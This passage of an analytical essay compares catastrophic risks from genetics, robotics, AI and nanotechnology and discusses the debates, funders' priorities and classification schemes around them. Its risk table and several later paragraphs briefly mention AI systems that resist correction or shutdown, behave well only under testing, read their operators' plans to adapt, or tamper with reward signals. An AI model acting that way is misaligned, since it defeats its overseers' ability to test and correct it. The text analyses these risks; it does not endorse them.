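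But Foresight Institute's *Fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* quotes Kurzweil as accepting relinquishment "at the right level", with the institute's proposed guideline as an example. Under the guideline, developers would not build machines that could replicate in the natural environment. Everything else would go ahead, along with work on defences. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes him as saying that GNR "cannot be stopped" and that broad relinquishment would only distract people from developing legal standards and defensive technologies.

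Max More, a philosopher who promoted human enhancement, was harsher. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he wrote that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that would become a "frightening dystopia" if governments enforced it by coercion. The nuclear example is weaker than he suggests. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. But controls on uranium and plutonium deserve much of the credit, and Joy himself argued that GNR needs no such rare materials.

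Kurzweil's version would give up much less than Joy's, but it can be harder to enforce. Joy observed that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. An inspector can see whether a country has any laboratories of a certain kind much more easily than whether one laboratory among thousands is making the single forbidden product.

Kurzweil also assumed that defences would improve along with the dangers, but nothing guarantees that they will. Covid-19 spread around the world within about three months, and even the fastest vaccines took most of a year. Joy rejected defensive shields as too dangerous, but had no answer for countries that refused to give up any of the technologies.

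Joy and Kurzweil later moved much closer in their views, with Joy backing defences and Kurzweil wanting to withhold a particular piece of knowledge. In a joint *New York Times* article in October 2005, they objected to the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and called for both limits on publishing such information and a large programme of defences against new viruses. A few months later Kleiner Perkins, the venture capital firm where Joy had become a partner, announced a $200 million fund for companies working on pandemics and biodefence.

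The debate between Joy and Kurzweil also left a trace in American law. Kurzweil testified to a congressional committee in April 2003, while Congress was considering a bill to fund nanotechnology. The act passed in December. Its main purpose was to fund more nanotechnology, but it also ordered a study of responsible development, whose topics were to include self-replicating machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. These topics are close to Joy and Kurzweil's concerns, though other people had raised some of them too.

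### The NBIC programme and its opponents

The National Science Foundation treated convergence as a reason for funding. According to ETC Group's *The Strategy for Converging Technologies* (2003), 81 people from government, universities and industry took part in the 2001 NBIC workshop, which senior White House officials helped open. In a report of more than 400 pages, the participants recommended making converging technologies for "enhancing human performance" a national research priority.

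The organisers had asked for projects that could work within 10 to 20 years. One proposal was a Human Cognome Project, which would map the mind much as geneticists had mapped the genome. Another, "The Communicator", would monitor people's heartbeat and sweating, show others how they felt, and adjust the information they received to reduce stress. A third, "Socio-Tech", would predict socially disruptive events so that governments could prevent them, and its proponents saw it as a weapon against terrorism.

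ETC Group is a hostile source, but it gives page references for these proposals and quotes many of them directly. It also counted words in the report:

| Subject | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Defence, the military or war | 210 |
| Disease | 97 |
| Productivity or efficiency | 91 |
| Poverty or hunger | 7 |
| Risk | 6 |
| Human rights | 2 |
| The precautionary principle | 0 |

The report mentions risk six times in 400 pages, which is very few for a set of technologies so close to the set that had alarmed Joy a year earlier. ETC Group itself warned that counting words is no substitute for reading, and added that the risks the report discussed were mostly to business and the military.

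Opponents used the BANG grouping. ETC Group objected that the workshop had included no civil society groups and only two disabled people, although helping disabled people was one of the workshop's main stated aims. It feared that physical enhancement would become a social obligation and further marginalize people who went without it. It wanted a broad public debate before any of the projects went ahead.

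The United Nations never adopted the convention on new technologies that ETC Group had proposed. At the Rio+20 conference in 2012, governments recognised a need for stronger technology assessment, which ETC Group had lobbied for, but they committed to very little.

NBIC lasted longer as a way of organising research. It never became a national programme on the scale of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but in 2016 the National Science Foundation named "growing convergence research" as one of its ten big ideas. In 2019 the foundation started the Convergence Accelerator, which offered teams up to $750,000 for a first stage and up to $5 million for a second. Topics included quantum technology and the ocean economy, so the foundation had kept the idea that disciplines should work together but dropped NBIC's list of four fields.

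### The Lifeboat Foundation

Joy's direct influence is clearest at the Lifeboat Foundation, a small American nonprofit that aims to protect humanity from the existential risks of advanced technology. Its mission statement lists genetic engineering, nanotechnology and "robotics/AI", which together make up GRAIN. The foundation's *FAQ*, written before 2020, repeats part of Joy's essay almost word for word, including his question about how high the extinction risks are and the answers he took from Leslie and Kurzweil. It also lists Joy and Kurzweil as backers of one of the foundation's proposals.

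The Lifeboat Foundation proposed BioShield, a $100 billion programme to speed up the development of antiviral technologies. (Project BioShield, a US government programme, was much smaller.) For nanotechnology, Lifeboat proposed NanoShield, a network that would detect and stop dangerous machines, somewhat like an immune system. For robotics, it supported research on "Friendly AI" by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. So even an organisation that adopted Bill Joy's whole list of dangerous technologies had a separate defence for each one.

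Lifeboat shared Joy's alarm but mostly followed Kurzweil's remedy. It thought dangerous technologies usually could not be slowed down, so it wanted to speed up the defences and supported relinquishment only "when feasible". Joy had warned in 2000 that a nanotechnological shield could attack the living world it was supposed to protect. Lifeboat admitted that a software bug or hackers could make NanoShield destructive and that its owners might use it to oppress people, but supported it anyway.

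Lifeboat wanted self-sustaining colonies in space in case the shields failed. It calculated that the Earth would need security six million times as strict as a colony's to have the same chance of survival, apparently because the Earth had about six million times as many people. This calculation applies the arithmetic of many actors to a much smaller N, but it leaves out how fragile a colony would be, since one person who damaged the air supply could kill everybody there. Several independent colonies would still make extinction less likely, but they would do little for the people left on Earth.

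Neither shield exists. Lifeboat expected that a nanotechnological arms race might become possible by 2020, which was far too early.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge has had much more influence on academic research. The philosopher Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, proposed it in 2012. Price has written that the idea began with a taxi ride in Copenhagen, when Tallinn told him that in pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

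Their founding statement named possible extinction-level dangers from AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and extreme climate change. They wrote that the risks were hard to assess, and that this was itself a cause for concern. They wanted some of Cambridge's scientists to work on the problem.

The founders' list looks a lot like GRAIN without robotics. Rees knew Joy's argument, which he had discussed in *Our Final Century* (2003). But the list also includes climate change, which doesn't copy itself and can't be caused by a small group, so the founders cannot have chosen their list by Joy's criteria. Joy may have influenced which technologies they included, but they grouped the dangers by how bad the outcome could be.

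The centre later organised much of its research by type of risk, with separate work on AI, biology and the environment. In 2016 Cambridge also opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with a £10 million grant for AI alone. Price was its academic director.

### Wilson's single treaty

In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, Wilson makes the most detailed legal proposal for treating the technologies together, a single binding treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. It would provide for a body of experts, a review mechanism, rules for scientists and laboratories, oversight of scientific publications, and public access to information. It would also apply the precautionary principle, under which governments may or must act against a serious danger before scientists have established how likely it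 is.

Much of his case rests on gaps in existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but largely does not restrict peaceful research, even if somebody could misuse the results or a microbe could escape. It has no formal body to monitor compliance. Governments negotiated over an inspection system for seven years, until the United States withdrew from the talks in 2001. Joy had pointed to this convention as a foundation for verifying relinquishment.

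Wilson gives several reasons for a global treaty. Scientists could otherwise move to countries without rules, as the physicist Richard Seed threatened to do when the United States considered banning human cloning. Countries might also race one another and neglect safety, or fear that regulation would put their industries at a disadvantage. These are good reasons for international rules, but they apply equally to three separate treaties.

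He argues for a single treaty because the technologies will overlap and new dangers will appear. He imagines a weapon in which a nanoparticle releases a lethal organism only when it detects certain genes, and an AI that invents new technologies using nanotechnology or bioengineering. Separate regulators might each leave such cases to the others. A flexible treaty could also be extended to cover a newly discovered danger without years of new negotiation.

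Wilson's second reason seems stronger than his first. Most of his examples combine two technologies, and two regulators could agree on who covers what. But diplomats are slow, and a treaty that could be extended to new technologies would save time. However, governments would have to accept strict rules in advance for technologies nobody has invented. When Wilson wrote, he concluded that only bioengineering posed an immediate risk, with AI and nanotechnology still to come.

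Governments have so far dealt with these subjects separately. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, and states discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks in Geneva.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Funders have to decide where the next grant will do the most good, and that may not be in addressing the largest danger. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was one of the first funders to compare catastrophic risks in this way. It began inside the charity evaluator GiveWell and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

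It uses three criteria. Importance is how much harm a problem could do, neglectedness is how little other people are already spending on it, and tractability is how much difference extra work would make. Effective altruists often write them as a product:

good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

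The three terms are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The intermediate quantities cancel, leaving the good done per dollar. Open Philanthropy used the criteria to guide its judgement and did not multiply numbers in this way.

The cost of increasing a field's funding by 1 percent varies widely. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014) put US government spending on biosecurity at about $5 billion in 2012, and identifiable funding for research on solar geoengineering at about $10 million a year worldwide. A 1 percent increase would cost $50 million for biosecurity and $100,000 for solar geoengineering research.

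Berger nevertheless put biosecurity first among the candidates, ahead of geoengineering and AI. Foundations gave it very little, and one might be able to improve how governments spent their much larger budgets. He was unsure about AI because most academic AI researchers did not seem to fear the rapid arrival of powerful autonomous systems. In a note in the same article, his colleague Holden Karnofsky disagreed and said the stakes were high enough to justify work with only a small chance of success. Nanotechnology had not yet been investigated.

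### Open Philanthropy's inquiry into nanotechnology

Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) examined whether molecular nanotechnology was possible, when it might arrive, what harm it could do, who was already working on it, and what a donor could usefully fund. Nick Beckstead, who wrote it, looked mainly at Drexler's later idea of fixed nanofactories. He interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty and the scientist Adam Marblestone, who advised Open Philanthropy. Beckstead disclosed that he had worked with Drexler.

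The interviewees generally thought that some form of the technology was possible in principle, but they disagreed about timing. Drexler and Phoenix said a dangerously powerful version might take less than a decade if somebody invested heavily and researchers agreed on how to build it. The other three expected it later. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), Marblestone called it extremely unlikely that the risks would arise within ten years, and they did not.

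Like Phoenix and Drexler, Beckstead worried less about grey goo than about the weapons that nanofactories could make. His examples were new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. The centrifuges would weaken one of the main barriers to nuclear weapons, so nanotechnology could be dangerous partly because it would increase nuclear risk.

The field was extremely neglected. In 2013, the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. The US government's nanotechnology initiative had more than $1.5 billion for 2015, but none of it went to a focused effort to build nanofactories.

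The main weakness of nanotechnology as a cause for donors was its low tractability. Policy research would probably have little effect without agreement on whether nanofactories were possible. A donor could pay for meetings to reach that agreement, but similar efforts had struggled before. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, but the money might also make the danger arrive sooner. Unlike AI, nanotechnology had no technical research agenda for safety. Drexler mainly suggested designing nanofactories that could make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons.

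That left monitoring, which Marblestone recommended. The interviewees thought anyone watching the field closely would notice dangerous progress well in advance, unless a government developed the technology in secret. Marblestone thought this was unlikely because no government was known to treat the technology as a priority, and people would notice gaps in chemical shipments and researchers' time.

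In early 2015, Open Philanthropy ranked nanotechnology in the fourth of five tiers, alongside large volcanic eruptions and most work on climate change. It rated the risk from nanotechnology as medium. It put geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids, in the second tier despite rating their risk lower, because it saw better opportunities to address them. Nanotechnology therefore ranked low largely because Open Philanthropy saw few useful things to fund.

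80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reaches a similar view. The career advice organisation notes that few people are trying to steer the technology, but also that few are investing in building it, which makes the problem less urgent. This is a good argument against funding work only because it is neglected, since a shortage of safety work matters most when other people are developing the technology quickly.

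In its plans for 2019, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute reported that discussion of long-term nanotechnology had almost disappeared within about ten years, although the science had continued to advance. Seth Baum, the institute's director, guessed that the reason was mainly social and that the subject had gone out of fashion. So few specialists were left that a journal published one of his papers on the subject after a single peer review, instead of the usual two or three.

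Marblestone's account gives some support to the social explanation. He said that futurists had made catastrophes seem closer than they were, and that many scientists then avoided the field because being associated with speculation and alarm could damage their careers. If so, warnings like Joy's may have slowed molecular nanotechnology without any treaty. But Marblestone stressed that he was not an expert on the history, and Jones told Beckstead that progress was slow mainly because the science is hard.

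Baum recommended a small initial investment to find out whether the subject deserved more attention. His institute hoped to receive some of the money, but the request was reasonable. Even when it is sensible to wait at first, people can keep waiting out of habit if nobody reviews the evidence.

### Why AI and biosecurity came first

Open Philanthropy (2015) ranked biosecurity first because it seemed the most threatening risk on the list, except possibly AI, and because there was plenty to fund. Better disease surveillance, for example, would help against natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones. Donors could see some results within years, even if no catastrophe occurred.

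AI became a higher priority for Open Philanthropy after the Future of Life Institute organised a conference in January 2015. An open letter that followed convinced Open Philanthropy that a wide range of experts thought useful preparation was possible. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research on AI risk, which made it less clear how much more money the field could use. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* reports a $1.2 million grant for work on AI risk and the hiring of a full-time biosecurity specialist.

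By 2016, AI was getting more of the senior staff's time than any other subject. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained the change using the three criteria. He considered AI extremely important because he saw at least a 10 percent chance that, within 20 years, it would transform the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He considered it neglected because most AI researchers were not working on reducing the risks. He had doubted its tractability most, but had come to think that researchers could already make progress on some technical problems, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward signal.

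In Coefficient Giving's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky also compared AI with other technologies that might change the world, including advanced biology, cheap clean energy and atomically precise manufacturing. AI stood out to him because it was advancing quickly, might need only a few more breakthroughs, and faced no obvious obstacle. He added that unexpectedly fast progress in AI could lead to unexpectedly fast progress in almost any of the others.

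That last point is Joy's third premise. Joy had treated the links between technologies as part of one large danger, but Karnofsky saw in them a reason to concentrate on the technology that could speed up the rest.

Much of his evidence came from unpublished conversations with three young AI researchers who were also his friends, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He admitted that they were not a representative sample, but AI has advanced so far since then that the 10 percent estimate now looks cautious, while nobody is close to building a nanofactory.

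Funding each risk separately also made it harder to fund comparisons between them. GCRI said in its 2019 plans that its work comparing risks had never received significant funding, because funders almost always supported work on specific ones. Some decisions need such comparisons. For instance, nuclear power might reduce the risk from climate change but increase the risk of nuclear war, and a specialist in only one of these risks cannot say which effect is larger.

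### Money and staff

The available figures measure different things, so they show only rough orders of magnitude. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research.

| Field | Figure | Year |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | About 1,100 full-time workers worldwide | 2025 |
| Biosecurity, US government | About $5 billion | 2012 |
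| Biological Weapons Convention | Four posts in its support unit | Since 2023 |
| Nanoscale research, US government | About $2.2 billion requested | 2025 |
| Molecular nanotechnology, Foresight Institute | $814,135 in revenue, for all its work | 2013 |
| Robotics | No separate figure for catastrophic risk | – |

Biology has by far the most uneven support. Governments spend billions on preparing for outbreaks, but the treaty that bans biological weapons has a very small staff. AI safety has grown quickly and still attracts large grants. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million on them within months.

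Robotics has no comparable community. People who worry about armed robots mostly work on arms control, and those who worry about a robot takeover mostly work on AI.

### Programmes that join AI and biology

Funders have since put part of the group back together, usually by pairing AI with biology.

In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It also called for the government to test leading AI models for biological risks. In September, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published an index that rates AI tools for biology by how much they could help someone cause harm. In November, OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a company that uses AI to develop biological defences. The trial with 153 novices, published in February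 2026, also needed expertise in both AI and biology.

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues on a Microsoft project reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the suppliers to improve the software, which then caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. AI specialists or biologists working alone would probably not have found and fixed the problem.

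The researchers also withheld the most sensitive data and gave it to an independent organisation, which decides who may see it. Joy and Kurzweil had asked for similar restraint over the 1918 virus, and Wilson had proposed oversight of publications. The researchers restricted only this data and left the rest of the research open.

Robotics may eventually join AI and genetics. The AI Action Plan recommended investment in automated laboratories that researchers can use over the internet. The laboratories' owners would need to check experiments as carefully as DNA suppliers check orders.

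## The objection that the grouping joins unlike risks

Programmes that pair AI with biology exist because some problems need both kinds of expertise. Critics of the wider grouping doubt that there is a similar reason to group all four technologies. A category of risks is useful if its members share causes, warning signs or remedies, because then work on one helps with the others. Natural and engineered pandemics form a useful category because, although they begin differently, disease surveillance, vaccines and clean indoor air help against both.

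The objection is that someone who learns that a danger belongs to GRAIN still knows almost nothing about how to prevent it. A person can hold this objection and still think that all four technologies are dangerous and that they sometimes speed one another up.

### Causes, warning times and defences

| | Genetics | Robotics | Artificial intelligence | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A microbe escapes from a laboratory | A fault in armed machines starts a fight | A faulty system disrupts vital services | A runaway replicator, though hardly anyone would build one by mistake |
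| Misuse | A small group releases an engineered disease | Drone attacks, so far on a local scale | Help with cyberattacks or pathogens | New weapons, if nanofactories existed |
| Conflict between states | Biological weapons, which could spread back to the attacker | Mass-produced autonomous weapons | A race to use systems before they are safe | An arms race in which striking first pays |
| Loss of human control | A microbe spreads and evolves | Mainly through AI | A system resists correction or shutdown | Machines copy themselves blindly |
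| Warning time | Perhaps none before the first patients | Years for a robot industry, minutes for an attack | Unknown, since a system may behave well in tests | Probably years of visible research, then hours to months |
| Possible defences | Surveillance, vaccines, masks, clean air | Jamming, shelters, arms control | Testing, monitoring, computer security | Heat and dust monitors; nothing that stops the machines |
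| Where access can be controlled | DNA suppliers, laboratories | Factories, parts | Chips, data centres, unreleased models | Nowhere yet; later, nanofactories |

The causes of these risks overlap more than the remedies do. All four technologies could play a part in a war between states, but so could nuclear weapons and ordinary missiles. Loss of control takes different forms in different technologies. A microbe can evolve resistance to a drug but cannot read its doctors' plans, whereas a capable AI system might be able to read its operators' plans and change its behaviour in response. A free-living nanomachine would be dangerous even without intelligence.

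The risks also differ in warning time. A health agency might learn of a new disease only after it had reached several countries, whereas people would almost certainly notice a robot industry as it grew.

The defences have the least in common. A government could limit access to both biology and AI through a few suppliers, but these would be DNA companies for biology and chipmakers for AI.

### Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy

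One of the earliest replies to Joy also took his technologies one at a time. John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use information, thought Joy was right to raise the alarm. But in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), they accused him of tunnel vision, meaning that he followed a technology into the future while ignoring everything around it. They titled another version *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*.

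Their model of a bad forecast came from nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that a uranium plant the size of a typewriter would power the family car. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century. It had about 100, because cost, protest, regulation and unforeseen technical problems had all limited construction.

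Brown and Duguid thought Joy had overlooked public resistance to biotechnology. Genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. Then European campaigners fought them in courts and parliaments, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. One supporter of the industry said food biotechnology was dead. The company behind StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from licensing it and then had to spend hundreds of millions dealing with contaminated crops.

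Brown and Duguid were too quick to write off genetically modified crops. Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of them in 2000 and about 190 million in 2019. Brown and Duguid had extrapolated from a few bad years, much as they accused others of extrapolating from good ones. Seed companies are also a poor guide to Joy's main fear, because a boycott works on a business that needs customers, and a terrorist or a secret weapons programme has none.

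The mistake about nanotechnology was different. Ralph Merkle, working with Drexler, had run computer simulations at Xerox's research centre that suggested molecular machines were possible in theory. Brown and Duguid called this a remarkable achievement but pointed out that nobody had a detailed plan for getting from a simulation to a working system. This part of their reply has held up best, since there is still no such plan.

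Brown and Duguid's treatment of robots has held up worst. They described software agents as good at sorting data but inept at anything that needs judgement or taste, and so as helpers more than rivals. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense and learning ability of a five-year-old. They cited a robotics conference in 2000 where experts rated the chance that robots would eventually displace humans as zero on a scale from zero to five. Machines now converse fluently and have reached gold-medal standard in mathematics. Brown and Duguid also said that artificial life would not threaten society until it could do such things as hold a debate, reach an agreement or survive a committee meeting, and AI agents can already do at least the first two.

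They thought Joy had made a different mistake about each technology, and that each technology would meet different obstacles. But they treated the three together when they responded to his view that self-replication was common to all of them.

They compared Joy with Thomas Malthus, the economist who feared that people would multiply faster than food. Malthus assumed that the population doubled every 25 years while food production grew by a fixed amount in the same period. Over 200 years that gives 2^8 = 256 times as many people but only 1 + 8 = 9 times as much food. The world's population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Malthus's formula did not account for families becoming smaller and farms more productive. His mistake also helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

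Brown and Duguid concluded that replication always depends on an environment, which society can change. A tropical seaweed was overrunning parts of the Mediterranean because nothing there ate it. People, unlike the native seaweeds, can organise a response. They have limited infections through hand washing, sanitary codes and rules on burial, and they can disconnect a computer from a network. Artificial replicators would be even easier to control, because the early ones would be fragile and need carefully prepared surroundings.

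This works well for nanomachines in a factory and fairly well for AI systems that need other people's chips, but less well for organisms. Brown and Duguid wrote that a virus that is too efficient kills its host and destroys its own means of spreading. But HIV usually takes years to kill people, who can infect others during that time, and it has killed more than 40 million. Mirror bacteria, like the seaweed, might have few natural enemies anywhere.

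The charge that Joy left out society is partly unfair. Brown and Duguid say he relied on scientists of good conscience refusing to do dangerous work, but he had also called for treaties and inspections. They wanted new institutions on the scale of those Americans founded in the early twentieth century or after the atomic bomb, but did not say what these should do about any particular technology. Their better point is that a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts, and they hoped Joy would be proved wrong because people had listened to him.

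### Vulnerability and exposure

Lists of dangerous technologies say what might strike humanity but not what condition humanity would be in at the time. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from the study of disasters to correct this:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, which depends on how many of the houses are in an earthquake zone. Halving each of the three would reduce the risk to an eighth.

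Liu and colleagues think researchers have concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected "boring" routes to catastrophe, in which a fairly small shock makes a fragile system collapse. Their examples of fragility include the world's dependence on a few staple crops, security flaws in computer chips that almost everyone uses, and a public that distrusts its government during an epidemic. They sort these weaknesses by origin. Some result from inaction, some from carelessness, and some from deliberate choices, as when an intelligence service keeps quiet about a software flaw in order to exploit it. A few are part of being human, such as the need for air and food.

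For GRAIN, this points to remedies that people can overlook when they list risks by technology, and that don't require predicting the next invention. Better ventilation reduces exposure to any airborne microbe, whoever made it. Running vital services on several kinds of software makes them less vulnerable to a single attack, whether or not an AI system planned it.

AI does not fit neatly into one entry on a list of risks, because a single use of it could reduce one risk and increase others. Liu and colleagues describe AI surveillance that might catch someone engineering a pandemic. The same surveillance could help a totalitarian regime find its opponents and could weaken nuclear deterrence by revealing where a rival hides its missiles.

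Their own classification of exposures partly restores the grouping. It places AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology with nuclear power, as dangers that societies bring on themselves indirectly while pursuing other aims. That description is too broad to set these technologies apart, since it also fits coal. An analysis of vulnerability helps only if it examines each technology separately.

Multiplying the formula's three terms is simplest if they do not affect one another, and this limit matters most for AI. Unlike an earthquake, a hostile and capable AI system might search for the weakest point in a society's defences, so vulnerability would depend partly on the hazard. Liu and colleagues accept that prevention is the only defence against a few very large hazards, such as a physics experiment that destroys the Earth. Runaway nanomachines that could digest all living matter would probably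 be another. Liu and colleagues also concede that their approach makes the subject more complicated and that a remedy can create new dangers.

However, listing hazards is compatible with studying vulnerability. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 United Nations report by Maxime Stauffer and colleagues that began with hazards, but looked for those that could set off a global catastrophe when combined with particular vulnerabilities and exposures.

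### Whose values the lists reflect

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a more political criticism. They argue that one outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", has dominated research on existential risk. This approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that it would be good for people to become something more than human. Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, so it favours creating many more happy people. Strong longtermism holds that, for some choices, the effects on the distant future matter most.

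Few people hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 percent were men. The main research centres are in a few rich places, and very wealthy donors pay for much of the work.

These values can change what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom, for example, has counted a permanent end to technological progress as a loss of humanity's potential. If people gave up advanced AI and molecular nanotechnology forever and lived comfortably for a billion years, that might be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, though Joy might have called it a success.

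This example is also the main reply to Cremer and Kemp, at least for GRAIN. Joy feared for people already alive and wanted to give technologies up, so the grouping cannot depend on techno-utopian values. ETC Group, which disliked nearly everything about the NBIC programme, worried about almost the same technologies. Wanting to prevent a billion deaths also requires no theory about the distant future. Cremer and Kemp would agree, since they think most people can accept that extinction is bad. The disagreement is about which risks are worth taking to avoid extinction and who should decide, so their criticism applies more to the choice of remedies than to the list.

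They also object that researchers using such lists treat AI as a single hazard, although the stories about how it might kill everyone differ widely and rely on different assumptions. A field that looks for one hazard able to kill everybody, they write, "will end up writing science fiction". They think researchers should instead ask how much a given development adds to the overall risk. But a truly new danger always involves some speculation at first, as in 1939, when nobody had evidence of a nuclear explosion.

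They also object that researchers assume technology cannot be stopped and so dismiss bans too quickly. They cite a 1976 convention against using changes to the weather or environment as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. But weather weapons had never worked very well, whereas AI is worth a great deal of money. The scientists who asked everyone not to create mirror bacteria may turn out to be a better example, because some of them had wanted to do the work themselves.

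The usual alternative to a ban is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which are which. Their doubt is reasonable, but drawing up a ban requires the same foresight.

Their strongest warning is that fear of extinction would give governments their best excuse yet to take emergency powers and keep them, as they have often done in past emergencies. A study they cite found that more people died in natural disasters when the executive used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. This may partly reflect worse governments, but it doesn't support the idea that such powers save lives. Brown and Duguid made a similar point in 2001, writing that exaggerated threats can make civil liberties look like a luxury. A frame that combines four frightening technologies into one enormous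 danger is especially easy to use as a justification for such powers.

### Sorting by systems and spread

Avin, Wintle and colleagues, including Martin Rees, propose an alternative to sorting risks by technology. Their *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) sorts disasters by what they damage, how the damage spreads and how people fail to stop it.

They define a critical system as anything whose failure would greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Examples include the climate, the cells of the body, food supplies and electricity. A regional failure becomes a global catastrophe only if it spreads. It can spread through nature, as dust does in the air, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through replicators. Prevention can fail because of individuals, relations between people, institutions, or a lack of cooperation between institutions.

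Their eight sample disasters include only two that come directly from the GRAIN technologies, an engineered pathogen and weaponised AI. The others are an asteroid, a supervolcano, a natural pandemic, the collapse of ecosystems, nuclear war, and the sudden end of a project to cool the planet. Applying the same method to all four technologies gives roughly this result:

| Scenario | What it damages first | How it spreads | How prevention might fail |
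|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics: engineered pathogen | People's bodies, then health care and food supply | Copying, helped by travel and air | Careless laboratories; a weapons treaty without inspections |
| Robotics: mass drone attack | People's bodies, public order | Mostly by transport, since drones do not multiply | States fail to agree on limits |
| Artificial intelligence: hostile or misused system | Power, communications, finance | Computer networks, perhaps copying | Weak security; developers in a race |
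| Nanotechnology: free-living replicator | Ecosystems | Copying, helped by wind and water | Nobody detects or stops the builder |

The risks from the four technologies have little in common, and each is more like some risk outside the group. A pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen resembles a natural pandemic far more than it resembles a drone attack. The airborne nanomachines that Freitas imagined blotting out the sun would belong with asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war, all of which could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Avin and colleagues suggest preparing for that whole group by developing food that does not depend on photosynthesis. People could start this work without deciding which disaster is most likely.

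The classification also treats self-replication as just one way for damage to spread, whereas Joy thought it set the new dangers apart. Dust from an asteroid, for example, spreads without replicating. Self-replication has the greatest effect when combined with another means of spreading. A virus carried by airline passengers spreads around the world much sooner than one carried by people travelling on foot.

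The method hides the part a technology plays before the disaster begins. If somebody used AI to design a pathogen, the result would appear in the table as a pathogen, with the same damage and spread as any other. The AI would appear only under failures of prevention, a part that Avin and colleagues did not fill in for their own scenarios because it requires much finer distinctions. For example, a pandemic that begins with a laboratory leak needs a different entry from one that begins because a government spent too little on monitoring animals. They also point out that a remedy that helps against several disasters is not automatically the best one, since cost and probability matter too.

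### Sorting by type of vulnerability

Bostrom's later classification starts from what people can do and what they stand to gain by it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom defines devastation as killing at least 15 percent of the world's people or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. He does not claim that the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

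He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can bring it about. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- **Type 2a:** powerful actors gain something by causing destruction, for instance when whichever state strikes first in a nuclear war survives.
- **Type 2b:** a great many people each gain by doing slight harm, and the harm adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming.
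- **Type 0:** a technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people set it off by accident.

In Type 1, greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a disease that killed billions, one success would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

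Bostrom places synthetic biology in Type 1 and a race to build superintelligence in Type 2a. He also notes that AI, drones and better sensors threaten nuclear deterrence, which is another case of Type 2a. The remaining entries here follow from his definitions:

| | Type 1 | Type 2a | Type 2b | Type 0 |
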